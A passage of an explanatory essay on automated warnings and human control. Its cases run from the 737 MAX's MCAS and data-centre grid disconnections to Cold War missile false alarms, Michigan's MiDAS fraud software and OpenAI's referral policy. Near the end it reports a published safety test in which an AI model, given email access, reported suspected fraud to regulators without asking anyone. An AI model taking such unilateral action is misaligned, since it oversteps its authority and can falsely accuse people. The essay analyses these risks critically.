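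The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor works, its reading falls as the nose comes down, and MCAS stops. On the Lion Air plane, the sensor MCAS was using read about 21 degrees too high, so the angle looked too steep even in level flight, and MCAS kept activating.

The Lion Air crew faced several problems they couldn't explain. The captain's control column shook, which is the stall warning, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, describes MCAS as undisclosed, so the pilots didn't know it existed. The captain reversed MCAS's nose-down pushes more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the plane dived.

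Two switches in the cockpit would have cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and stopped MCAS. The crew who flew the same plane the evening before had the same trouble, used those switches and landed safely in Jakarta. But according to KNKT, their entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault before the next flight. The KNKT report lists nine contributing factors. According to the summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy 2019), Boeing started the chain of events, but the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

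### Stopping MCAS without being able to undo it

The Ethiopian crew were better informed because, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator decided that airlines needed to know about MCAS and how to counter it. Regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but didn't require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

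The sensor failed just after take-off. In Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report* (2022), Ethiopia's transport minister says wrong data from the sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pitched the nose down until the pilot lost control. The crew used the two switches to stop MCAS, but this also disabled the electric motor they needed to move the stabiliser back. They then had to move it by turning a wheel by hand, and couldn't turn the wheel far enough, probably because the plane was flying so fast. They seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

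Investigators disagree about how much chance the crew had of recovering the plane. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the Ethiopian report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after wrong sensor data. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the sensor's vane had broken off when something hit it, most likely a bird. It also said that four months before the crash, Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline with the plane. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, it argued that the crew could have recovered the plane with the procedures that existed at the time.

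The NTSB may well be right that a correct sequence of steps would have saved the plane. But that doesn't establish how many crews would have found the sequence in six minutes, with the stall warning going, after reading about it and never practising it. The simulator experiments on operators don't help much, because those crews had working software to guide them. Neither side is entirely disinterested, since Boeing is an American company and the Ethiopian state owns the airline.

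The two crashes involved different failures of control. The Lion Air crew couldn't tell what the system was doing. The Ethiopian crew probably could, and they stopped it. But the switch they used also removed their means of undoing what the system had already done, which made it much less useful than it looks on a checklist.

Boeing announced a redesign of MCAS in 2019. The system would activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a wrong reading. A pilot would always be able to overcome its push by pulling on the control column.

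The first limit would probably have prevented both crashes, since only one sensor was wrong each time. But a second sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first's, unlike those of the two detectors on one loose mounting in the earlier example. A bird will rarely hit both vanes, but ice might block both. In that case, the other two limits still protect the crew. The drawback of the redesign is that MCAS does nothing when the sensors disagree, even if the plane is close to a stall. Pilots can accept this because they can fly without MCAS, which matters only in rare situations.

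### Qantas 72 had three sources of data

The Airbus A330 that flew as Qantas Flight 72 on 7 October 2008 had more redundancy than the 737 MAX, with three separate units supplying flight data such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of them started to send brief, wrong values, or "spikes", while the plane was cruising at 37,000 feet. Two minutes later the flight-control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the plane down. The plane later pitched down a second time, and the pilots had commanded neither movement, according to the ATSB (2009). At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

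The computers had a filter for this kind of error. When a value jumped suddenly, they ignored it and kept using the last good one for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if another arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as a real reading. They then calculated that the plane was close to a stall and lowered the nose to prevent one.

The investigators concluded that a design limitation in this software had combined with the fault in the data unit. According to the final report, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Qantas Flight 72*, this could happen only in "a very rare and specific situation". Two units were working throughout, so the plane had enough good data to recognise the bad unit. For three sensors to be safer than one, the software must always reject the one that disagrees.

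Altitude was a large part of why this crew recovered and the other two didn't. The plane lost about 650 feet in the first pitch-down, less than 2% of its height. At a descent rate of 10,000 feet per minute, a plane at 37,000 feet has nearly four minutes before it reaches the ground, while one at 5,000 feet, roughly where the Lion Air plane was flying, has 30 seconds.

The false signal was also brief. Once it had passed, the computers stopped commanding the nose down and the plane responded to the captain's controls again, so he could level it without first working out what was wrong. The MAX crews faced a command that kept coming back, and to stop it they had to identify the system responsible while many alarms were going off.

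The recovery owed a lot to the pilots' quick response but also to conditions they hadn't created. They couldn't be sure that the plane wouldn't dive again, so they landed within the hour at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia. Even their quick response couldn't have prevented the injuries, because people without seat belts hit the ceiling within seconds of the false command.

### Three dips in a minute

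The power-grid case began with a signal from a real fault. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, places the event in the area of the utility Dominion, in Virginia. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) describes what followed.

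Most faults on power lines are temporary, such as when a branch touches a wire and falls off. Grid companies therefore set a line to disconnect itself and then try to reconnect, which is a simple kind of self-repair. In one incident, the fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit, and the equipment correctly cleared each one. Nearby customers had six voltage dips within 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

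When the voltage dips, a data centre's uninterruptible power supply immediately switches the computers to batteries and, with the usual battery design, returns them to the grid as soon as the voltage is normal. But many of the data centres moved to their backup supply if they detected three dips within a minute, and stayed there until someone reconnected them by hand. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this rule "3 strikes you're out". The last column of the table applies it to the times that NERC recorded.

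| Time since the first dip | Cause | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The arrester fails | 1 |
| 0.5 s | Both ends of the line try to reconnect | 2 |
| 15.9 s | One end tries again | 3 |
| 21.3 s | The other end tries again | 4 |
| 76.2 s | The first end makes its last attempt | 2 |
| 81.7 s | The other end makes its last attempt | 2 |

At the third dip, the grid lost about 1,260 megawatts of demand almost at once. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres. The grid company's own equipment did not disconnect any of it.

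A small change at either the data centres or the power line would have avoided most of this. If the data centres' rule had required five dips instead of three, the dips would not have triggered it. Nor would they have triggered it if the line's attempts to reconnect had been just over a minute apart, because no minute would then have contained more than two dips. However, a longer wait between attempts keeps a line out of service when the fault has already cleared.

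When so much demand suddenly disappears, power stations are producing too much, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. This time the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators switched off equipment that was supporting it. NERC didn't consider either rise dangerous, but grid companies had traditionally planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, not of this much demand.

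### Every data centre did the right thing for itself

Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data-centre power systems at AWS, writes in a personal capacity in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the evening went well from inside a data centre, because the computers kept running. He argues that no individual setting was wrong, but that companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites all disconnected at the same time.

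The repair threshold from the theory, $C/(C+L)$, explains why a careful owner would choose such a sensitive setting. Suppose moving to backup power costs a data centre \$1,000 in fuel and wear ($C$), and a power failure would cost it \$1 million ($L$). Moving is then worthwhile if the chance of a power failure is above about 0.1%. After three dips in a minute, the chance could easily be that high. But $C$ leaves out the cost to everyone else on the grid, which is tiny when one building disconnects and may be very large when dozens do.

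The manual reconnection probably has a similar explanation. Three dips suggest that the supply may fail again, and batteries last only long enough to start a generator, so an owner would want someone to check the supply before reconnecting. Some data centres instead use a backup system with a flywheel and a diesel engine, which typically has to be switched back by hand. Manual reconnection can also help the grid, because 1,260 megawatts returning at once would cause another sudden imbalance. But people have little reason to hurry when their building is running normally, and the demand stayed off the grid for hours.

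Grid operators had no chance to prevent the loss, because they couldn't see the data centres' counters and the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. In its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC says such losses leave little or no room for people to respond in real time. The operators dealt with the consequences competently.

PJM reports another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in the same area in February 2025, and one of about 3,800 on 22 July 2026, the largest in its history. In 2026, 2,970 megawatts left the grid when a line failed. The voltage then rose, which drove another 1,099 megawatts onto backup power. These two figures add up to more than the total, and PJM calls its findings preliminary. In the repair-storm formula, $R$ was about 0.37, well below 1, and PJM mentions no further wave. But each additional data centre that connects to the same part of the grid could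 raise $R$.

Savalia treats the 2024 and 2026 losses as the same failure, and in both cases the customers' own equipment disconnected them. But PJM describes a single fault in 2026, with the first large loss as soon as the line failed, so a rule that waits for three dips doesn't seem to explain it. Savalia thinks the 2024 problem was a lack of coordination between the data centres' settings and the grid's, and asks grid companies to publish how their lines reconnect. A PJM official said the data centres in the 2026 event were simply too sensitive. Savalia could be right about 2024 and the official about 2026, in which case abolishing the counting rule would have prevented most of the 2024 loss but little of the 2026 loss.

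### NERC's advice and its slower rules

NERC writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States they need approval from FERC, the federal energy regulator. NERC's review of the 2024 event, published in January 2025, was only advisory. NERC recommended that grid companies model how large customers respond to faults, consider the possible loss of demand when they set lines to reconnect, and agree on how quickly customers may return. It also asked whether its rules should cover data centres.

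In September 2025 it issued a formal alert with recommendations. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked the procedures to manage these risks. On 4 May 2026 it therefore issued a stronger alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "Essential Actions". Several bear directly on what went wrong in Virginia:

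- Planners should collect the settings of data centres' backup supplies, and the voltage and timing at which the sites would reconnect.
- They should study which faults could make many data centres disconnect together.
- Owners of power lines should test new data centres, where possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers running.
- They should install recorders that capture what each site does during a disturbance.
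- Grid operators should have a direct way to communicate with the data centres.

Despite the name, the actions were not mandatory. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the actions. The alert went to grid companies rather than data centres because NERC did not regulate data centres.

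On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards and submit the first set by the end of the year. The order set no immediate requirements for data centres (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). One draft that NERC (2026) opened for comment covers the coordination of protection equipment, the problem Savalia describes. The drafts passed their final ballot in October and would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100,000 volts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

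These standards don't yet include the most important requirement, that data centres "ride through" a brief dip by staying connected to the grid. PJM expects NERC to add this in 2027, but on 16 November 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules from January 2027. Existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM (2026) claims that the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. This is plausible, but PJM is the organisation proposing the rules. Texas has had ride-through rules since August 2026, according to Savalia.

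Compliance will be expensive for some sites. Savalia says some existing equipment can't ride through these dips, and some changes would take years. Riding through also exposes the computers to more of each disturbance, so the data centres would take on more risk to protect everyone else.

### How much one accident can prove

An accident report can establish from a single well-documented case that a mechanism is real. Qantas 72 showed that a false dive was possible despite three data units and a filter. The reports are also detailed enough to test a remedy on paper, for instance by checking whether a count of five would have kept the data centres connected.

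Accident reports can't establish how often the mechanism occurs. Qantas 72 was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. A single event in that many hours is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true rate anywhere between one in 5 million hours and one in about 1.1 billion. Even this range assumes that nobody missed a milder case.

People miss some malfunctions that don't end in an accident. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned and the crew recovered, but their log entry was incomplete. If the fault had disappeared overnight, investigators might never have connected that flight with MCAS, and anyone counting malfunctions would have left it out. Accident reports, like outage reports, also omit successes, such as flights on which similar software prevented a stall.

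Figures for the power grid may improve. According to Savalia, NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 megawatts from data centres in 2025 and many of more than 100 megawatts. These counts include only failures. The recorders described in NERC's alert would also capture faults during which data centres stayed connected. With both numbers, engineers could calculate how often a fault makes a data centre disconnect.

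## Cases in which automatic warnings led governments and organisations to act

MCAS and the data centres' power supplies did their damage directly, but a false warning can also do harm through the people who act on it. The time these people have had to decide has ranged from a few seconds, for an earthquake alert, to several months, for an AI company deciding whether to call the police. Those with the least time did not make the worst decisions, although one would expect people to judge a warning better when they have longer to think.

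### An earthquake that never happened

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, an automatic system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, issued a false warning of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The warning reached phones in Nevada and California. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that even people hundreds of miles away were told to drop and hold on to something sturdy.

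ShakeAlert has to issue earthquake alerts without a person approving them first. The most damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach someone 35 kilometres away in about ten seconds. If a seismologist spent a minute checking the data, the waves would travel about 210 kilometres in that time, and the alert would come too late for nearly everyone in danger.

The software therefore compares sensors with each other and needs data from at least four, about 20 kilometres apart, so one faulty sensor or passing lorry can't set off an alert (FOX 10 Phoenix, *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, 2025). On 4 December it received false readings from five. USGS (2026) traced three to a communications fault between Reno and the data-processing centres. The fourth station had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise.

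The errors weren't independent, as with the two detectors on one loose mounting. One fault produced three of the false readings, so only one more was needed to reach four, and two occurred. The software could require the four readings to arrive over different communication links, but it would then detect some real earthquakes later, or miss them, where stations are sparse. USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping the alerts extremely fast.

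People checked the data only after the alert had gone out. Staff on round-the-clock watch saw that the alert was false and withdrew it, and the earthquake was gone from the USGS website by 8:20, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025). USGS also posted a cancellation on social media, which probably reached far fewer people than the alert had. A USGS geophysicist says in KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* that it was likely the agency's first completely false earthquake report.

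For most people, the false alert meant a minute under a table, while a real alert could save lives. The repair threshold therefore justifies sending such alerts even if many turn out to be false. But that calculation treats each alert separately, and people who have hidden under a table for nothing may not do it next time.

### Whether false alarms wear out the public

Tornado warnings are better evidence on this question than earthquake alerts because there are far more of them, and most are wrong. In 2008, 75% of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings were false alarms, meaning that no confirmed tornado touched down in the area and period the warning covered.

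Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using casualty data from 1986 onwards. After adjustment for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

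They also concluded that forecasters couldn't reduce casualties just by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, because people would respond less to all warnings, which would offset the lives saved by the extra correct ones.

Later surveys differ on whether false alarms make people less responsive. One found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, although they had little idea how common false alarms were there. Both findings can be true, because people can become less responsive without keeping count. Another set of surveys, covering more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to shelter.

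Surveys record what people remember doing or expect to do, and many people exaggerate how careful they are. Casualty figures record actual outcomes, but they don't show whether the victims ignored a warning, never received one or had nowhere safe to go. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Someone whose town was spared may still think the warning was a good one after hearing that the tornado hit the next town.

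The casualty result is hard to dismiss because the effect is large and casualties are the outcome that matters. It probably doesn't apply to a single mistake like the one in Nevada. But if USGS made ShakeAlert much more sensitive, it would have to consider the harm from people no longer responding to alerts.

### Phones that report crashes to the emergency services

Crash detection in a phone allows a little more time than ShakeAlert for a person to intervene. Apple introduced the feature in 2022. When an iPhone detects what seems to be a severe car crash, it sounds an alarm and calls the emergency services if the owner doesn't cancel within about 20 seconds. The European Union has required a similar system, eCall, in new car models since 2018. After a serious crash, eCall dials the emergency number and opens a voice line between the operator and the people in the car.

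Apple's crash-detection feature registered falls on ski slopes as car crashes. The Colorado Sun reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic calls from skiers' devices over one weekend in late 2022, and that none involved an emergency. The county received 185 such calls in ten days in January 2023, according to The New York Times.

Skiers wearing helmets and thick jackets often didn't hear the alarm, so they didn't respond to it. An unconscious driver doesn't respond either, so a lack of response is poor evidence that someone needs help. The proposed phone app for patients with defibrillators would have the same problem.

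Dispatchers adapted by calling the phone back. If nobody answered, they could give its location to the ski patrol, whose staff were already on the mountain and could look for an injured person with less effort than an ambulance crew. A location on a ski slope also suggested a false alarm, since cars rarely crash there. Apple later adjusted the detection in software updates.

Ignoring the automatic calls altogether would have been risky. Although none of the 71 calls was a real emergency, the true share of emergencies could still be as high as 4% (at 95% confidence, if the calls were independent). A 4% chance that someone is lying unconscious in the snow easily justifies a phone call. But each call back takes a dispatcher away from other callers, who are much more likely to need help, and Apple doesn't pay for the dispatcher's time.

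### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could have taken much less. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how officers used that time. Satellites detected the heat of a launch, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile. A cloud or fire that caused a false detection by satellite was therefore unlikely to cause one by radar as well.

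The officers had a lot of practice. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, as well as 3,703 routine conferences. None of the detections was an attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that assessed these warnings, showed a large Soviet attack. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed the same. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says that officials decided there was no attack after six minutes, because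 the satellites had not confirmed one either.

The apparent attack came from software that was simulating one to test NORAD's computers. Its output somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

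The chip that failed the following June was easier to identify. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, worth less than 50 cents, randomly changed some zeros to twos.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents. The documents disagree on some details, so the times are approximate.

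| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles launched from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
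| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a higher-level conference |
| 2:51 | A flying command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, and these showed no missiles. The officers noticed that the numbers on the screens followed no pattern expected in an attack and differed between command posts. Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the warning was false.

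Yet the incident lasted 33 minutes. The duty officer called the higher-level conference after everyone had stopped believing the warning. Hart and Goldwater say he did so to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But to dismiss the warning formally, he had to escalate it first, and this set off precautions, including the take-off in the Pacific.

Podvig finds the senators' explanation too generous. He thinks the officers followed their checklists because the checklists gave them no option to distrust the display, and nobody felt able to invent one. The duty officer's procedure gave him no quick way to reject the warning, though he may just have been thorough, since wrongly dismissing it would have been far worse than half an hour of confusion.

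On 6 June the error returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although it knew that the alarm three days earlier had been false. It ended its alert 13 minutes after the conference ended.

Hart and Goldwater defend SAC's precautions because arriving missiles would destroy any bombers still on the ground, and starting the bombers' engines does not launch an attack. In terms of the repair threshold, $C$ was small and $L$ was enormous. They conclude that the United States was never close to nuclear war and that the human part of the system corrected the mechanical part.

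That seems right for June 1980, but $C$ depends on what the other side is doing. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same false alarm might have led officers to launch bombers if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, an official could not rule it out. If each side's precautions triggered more on the other, the result would be a repair storm between two nuclear powers.

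Officials preferred to blame a cheap chip, and Sagan thought this distracted them from problems in the design. One obvious problem was that NORAD couldn't see what its own equipment was sending to the other command posts. When SAC phoned to ask about the missiles, NORAD's staff didn't know where the numbers came from.

NORAD then installed a display of its outgoing messages and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's information with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. This comparison was probably the most valuable change, because it used data that had always been available and would also help against faults that nobody had thought of.

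### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at a Soviet control centre and a screen showed the word "LAUNCH". Within minutes the software reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he was far from certain.

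His crew checked the computers and found no malfunction, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. But they also looked at the satellite's pictures themselves and saw no launch. This check was only partly independent, because the pictures came from the same satellite as the alarm. It worked because the software had misread the light. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* attributes the error to sunlight reflected from cloud tops and says programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

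Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence in the first few minutes because they could only detect missiles well after launch. Petrov also reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with just five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable.

Podvig thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The software had sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, probably as far as the General Staff, so Petrov couldn't have stopped it. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly often, and Podvig finds no evidence that officers there were preparing to act on this one. The Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching missiles. At most, its leaders would have issued a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to pass through the system but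 doesn't launch missiles.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, likewise told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars. Podvig's evidence comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, and nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed their plan. Still, the plan meant that they did not have to trust a satellite. An explosion confirms an attack about as independently as anything could, but a country can wait for one only if enough of its missiles will survive.

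On 13 January 1978, training data caused a false alarm in the Soviet Union. A commander at a radar site in the Far East was demonstrating the system to a visiting party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The command centres received a warning of a missile attack from China. Officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the first simulated missile was due to land.

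### What governments promise about human control

Several nuclear-armed governments have since promised to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed July 2026) lists statements by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan. In May 2026 the United States repeated that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both when informing the president's decision to use nuclear weapons and when carrying it out. India told a UN committee in October that humans should make such decisions, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

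These governments have been less willing to accept terms set by other states. The UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026). Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

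The promises to keep people in the loop would not have changed much in 1980. People were in the loop throughout, and a faulty chip still led them to send crews to their bombers twice. A second source of data and enough time to look at it helped them, but the promises guarantee neither. Podvig (2023) asks what would have happened if the officers had been looking at an AI system's assessment instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

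The American wording is more useful than a promise about the launch order alone, because it also covers the information the president receives. But the Arms Control Association notes that the governments have not agreed on definitions of how they may use AI in nuclear operations and are not negotiating any. Without such definitions, an officer who reads an AI-written summary aloud to the president could arguably count as a human in the loop.

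Russia's published doctrine has become more worrying. Since 2020 it has allowed the use of nuclear weapons after "reliable data" on a missile launch against Russia or its allies. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep opponents guessing, and that Russia probably still prefers to wait. If it doesn't, the warning system matters much more than it did in Petrov's time.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

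In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that compared benefit claimants' statements with their employers' reports. Until August 2015, MiDAS could also classify a mismatch as fraud and impose the penalty without human review, although the agency had far more time to check a warning than any missile officer.

Some of the mismatches arose because employers reported wages by quarter and MiDAS sometimes spread them evenly over the weeks. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, this method would show wages of about $460 a week for the whole quarter. The person would then seem to have been working while claiming.

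MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. If they didn't reply within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud against them. The state demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount and 12% interest. Someone who had received $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned about the finding only when it did so.

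After a later review, the agency reversed about 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone (about 34,000) and 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. A reversal doesn't prove that the person had claimed correctly, since an honest mistake on a form can also lead to an overpayment. But a finding of fraud requires evidence of intent, which a mismatch between two records can't provide.

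Error rates were much lower when staff were involved, but still very high, so having a person somewhere in the process wasn't enough. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much the staff helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. An employee who sees only the mismatch has too little information to check the system's decision, as does an engineer who approves a repair after reading only the software's summary.

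Claimants exposed the errors by appealing and suing, with help from lawyers and legal clinics. Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022, when some people had waited almost nine years, the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

The agency had automated penalties, the step that did the most harm and gained the least from automation. It can make sense to stop a suspicious payment quickly, but a penalty for a payment made last year can wait until someone phones the claimant.

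### When an AI company should call the police

OpenAI had people review its software's warnings. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

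In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI says that its automatic system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. About a dozen employees looked at the case, and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. These details come from the Wall Street Journal, as retold in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, an American law firm that represents plaintiffs and is hardly neutral.

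OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said the account didn't meet this threshold because reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. Requiring imminent danger excludes most early warnings, since somebody eight months away from an attack may not have plans yet, and attackers don't necessarily describe their plans to a chatbot.

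She kept using ChatGPT after the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had published her name, according to The Canadian Press (2026). Banning an account can also leave the danger in place and make it harder to detect, because the company can no longer see what the person does next.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to improve its detection and said it would now refer the same account to the police. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes the company as basing this on "the benefit of our continued learnings". Canadian ministers had already called a meeting with the company disappointing.

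In hindsight, OpenAI clearly should have reported this user. Setting a general rule is much harder because it would also apply to users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, such as novelists and angry teenagers. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI finds 1,000 such accounts a year and that 5 of the users will attack someone. If it reports all of them, 995 reports will be about people who will not attack anyone.

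Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do. If a missed attack does a thousand times as much harm as a discreet check on an innocent person, and the check would prevent the attack, the threshold $C/(C+L)$ is about 0.1%. The reports have a precision of 0.5%, so the police should check everyone reported. If they send armed officers to the door instead, and this does twenty times as much harm as a discreet check, the threshold rises to about 2% and the visits are not justified.

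Too much reporting causes other problems. Police officers who receive a thousand reports may stop reading them carefully, and people with violent thoughts may stop telling anyone about them, including a chatbot that might have urged them to get help. Too little reporting can lead to deaths, though nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented this attack. The police would still have had to find something they could act on and to monitor her for months.

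OpenAI could learn more if it counted the accounts it refers to the police and published the total, and if the police told it what they found. Without this information, each new scandal is likely to push the referral threshold up or down, depending on the kind of mistake involved.

### A model that reported wrongdoing by itself

At OpenAI, software raised the alarm and people decided whom to tell. In safety tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes did both. In one test, the model worked for a fictional drug company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly in line with its values. It found evidence that the company had falsified clinical trial results and reported the fraud to US regulators without asking anyone.

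Ordinary users don't normally give a model such instructions together with that much access. The test shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur at a real company. Anthropic presented the behaviour as a finding about the model, not a feature, and warned that the model could make mistakes if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

That is a serious problem, because someone who looks at a company's files for ten minutes can easily mistake test data for forged results. A human employee could ask a colleague or check the next day for an innocent explanation. A false accusation can do harm even if the regulator later dismisses it, and an email cannot be taken back.

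A model that never reports anything could help conceal a fraud that injures patients. As a middle course, the model could refuse to continue and describe its concerns to a person whose job is to investigate them. This fails if that person is involved in the fraud, so companies may need a second contact outside the usual chain of command. The model would have L1 authority for accusations, whatever its level for routine work.

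### What made a warning hard to decline

Part of the difference between these cases lies in what happened if nobody made a decision.

| Warning | Time for judgement | Evidence people could check | Result if nobody decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| False earthquake in Nevada | Seconds | None in time | The alert went out |
| Skier's phone | 20 seconds for the skier, minutes for the dispatcher | The phone's location and a call back | The phone called the emergency services |
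| Missile attack, June 1980 | Minutes | Direct data from satellites and radars | No launch, but precautions continued |
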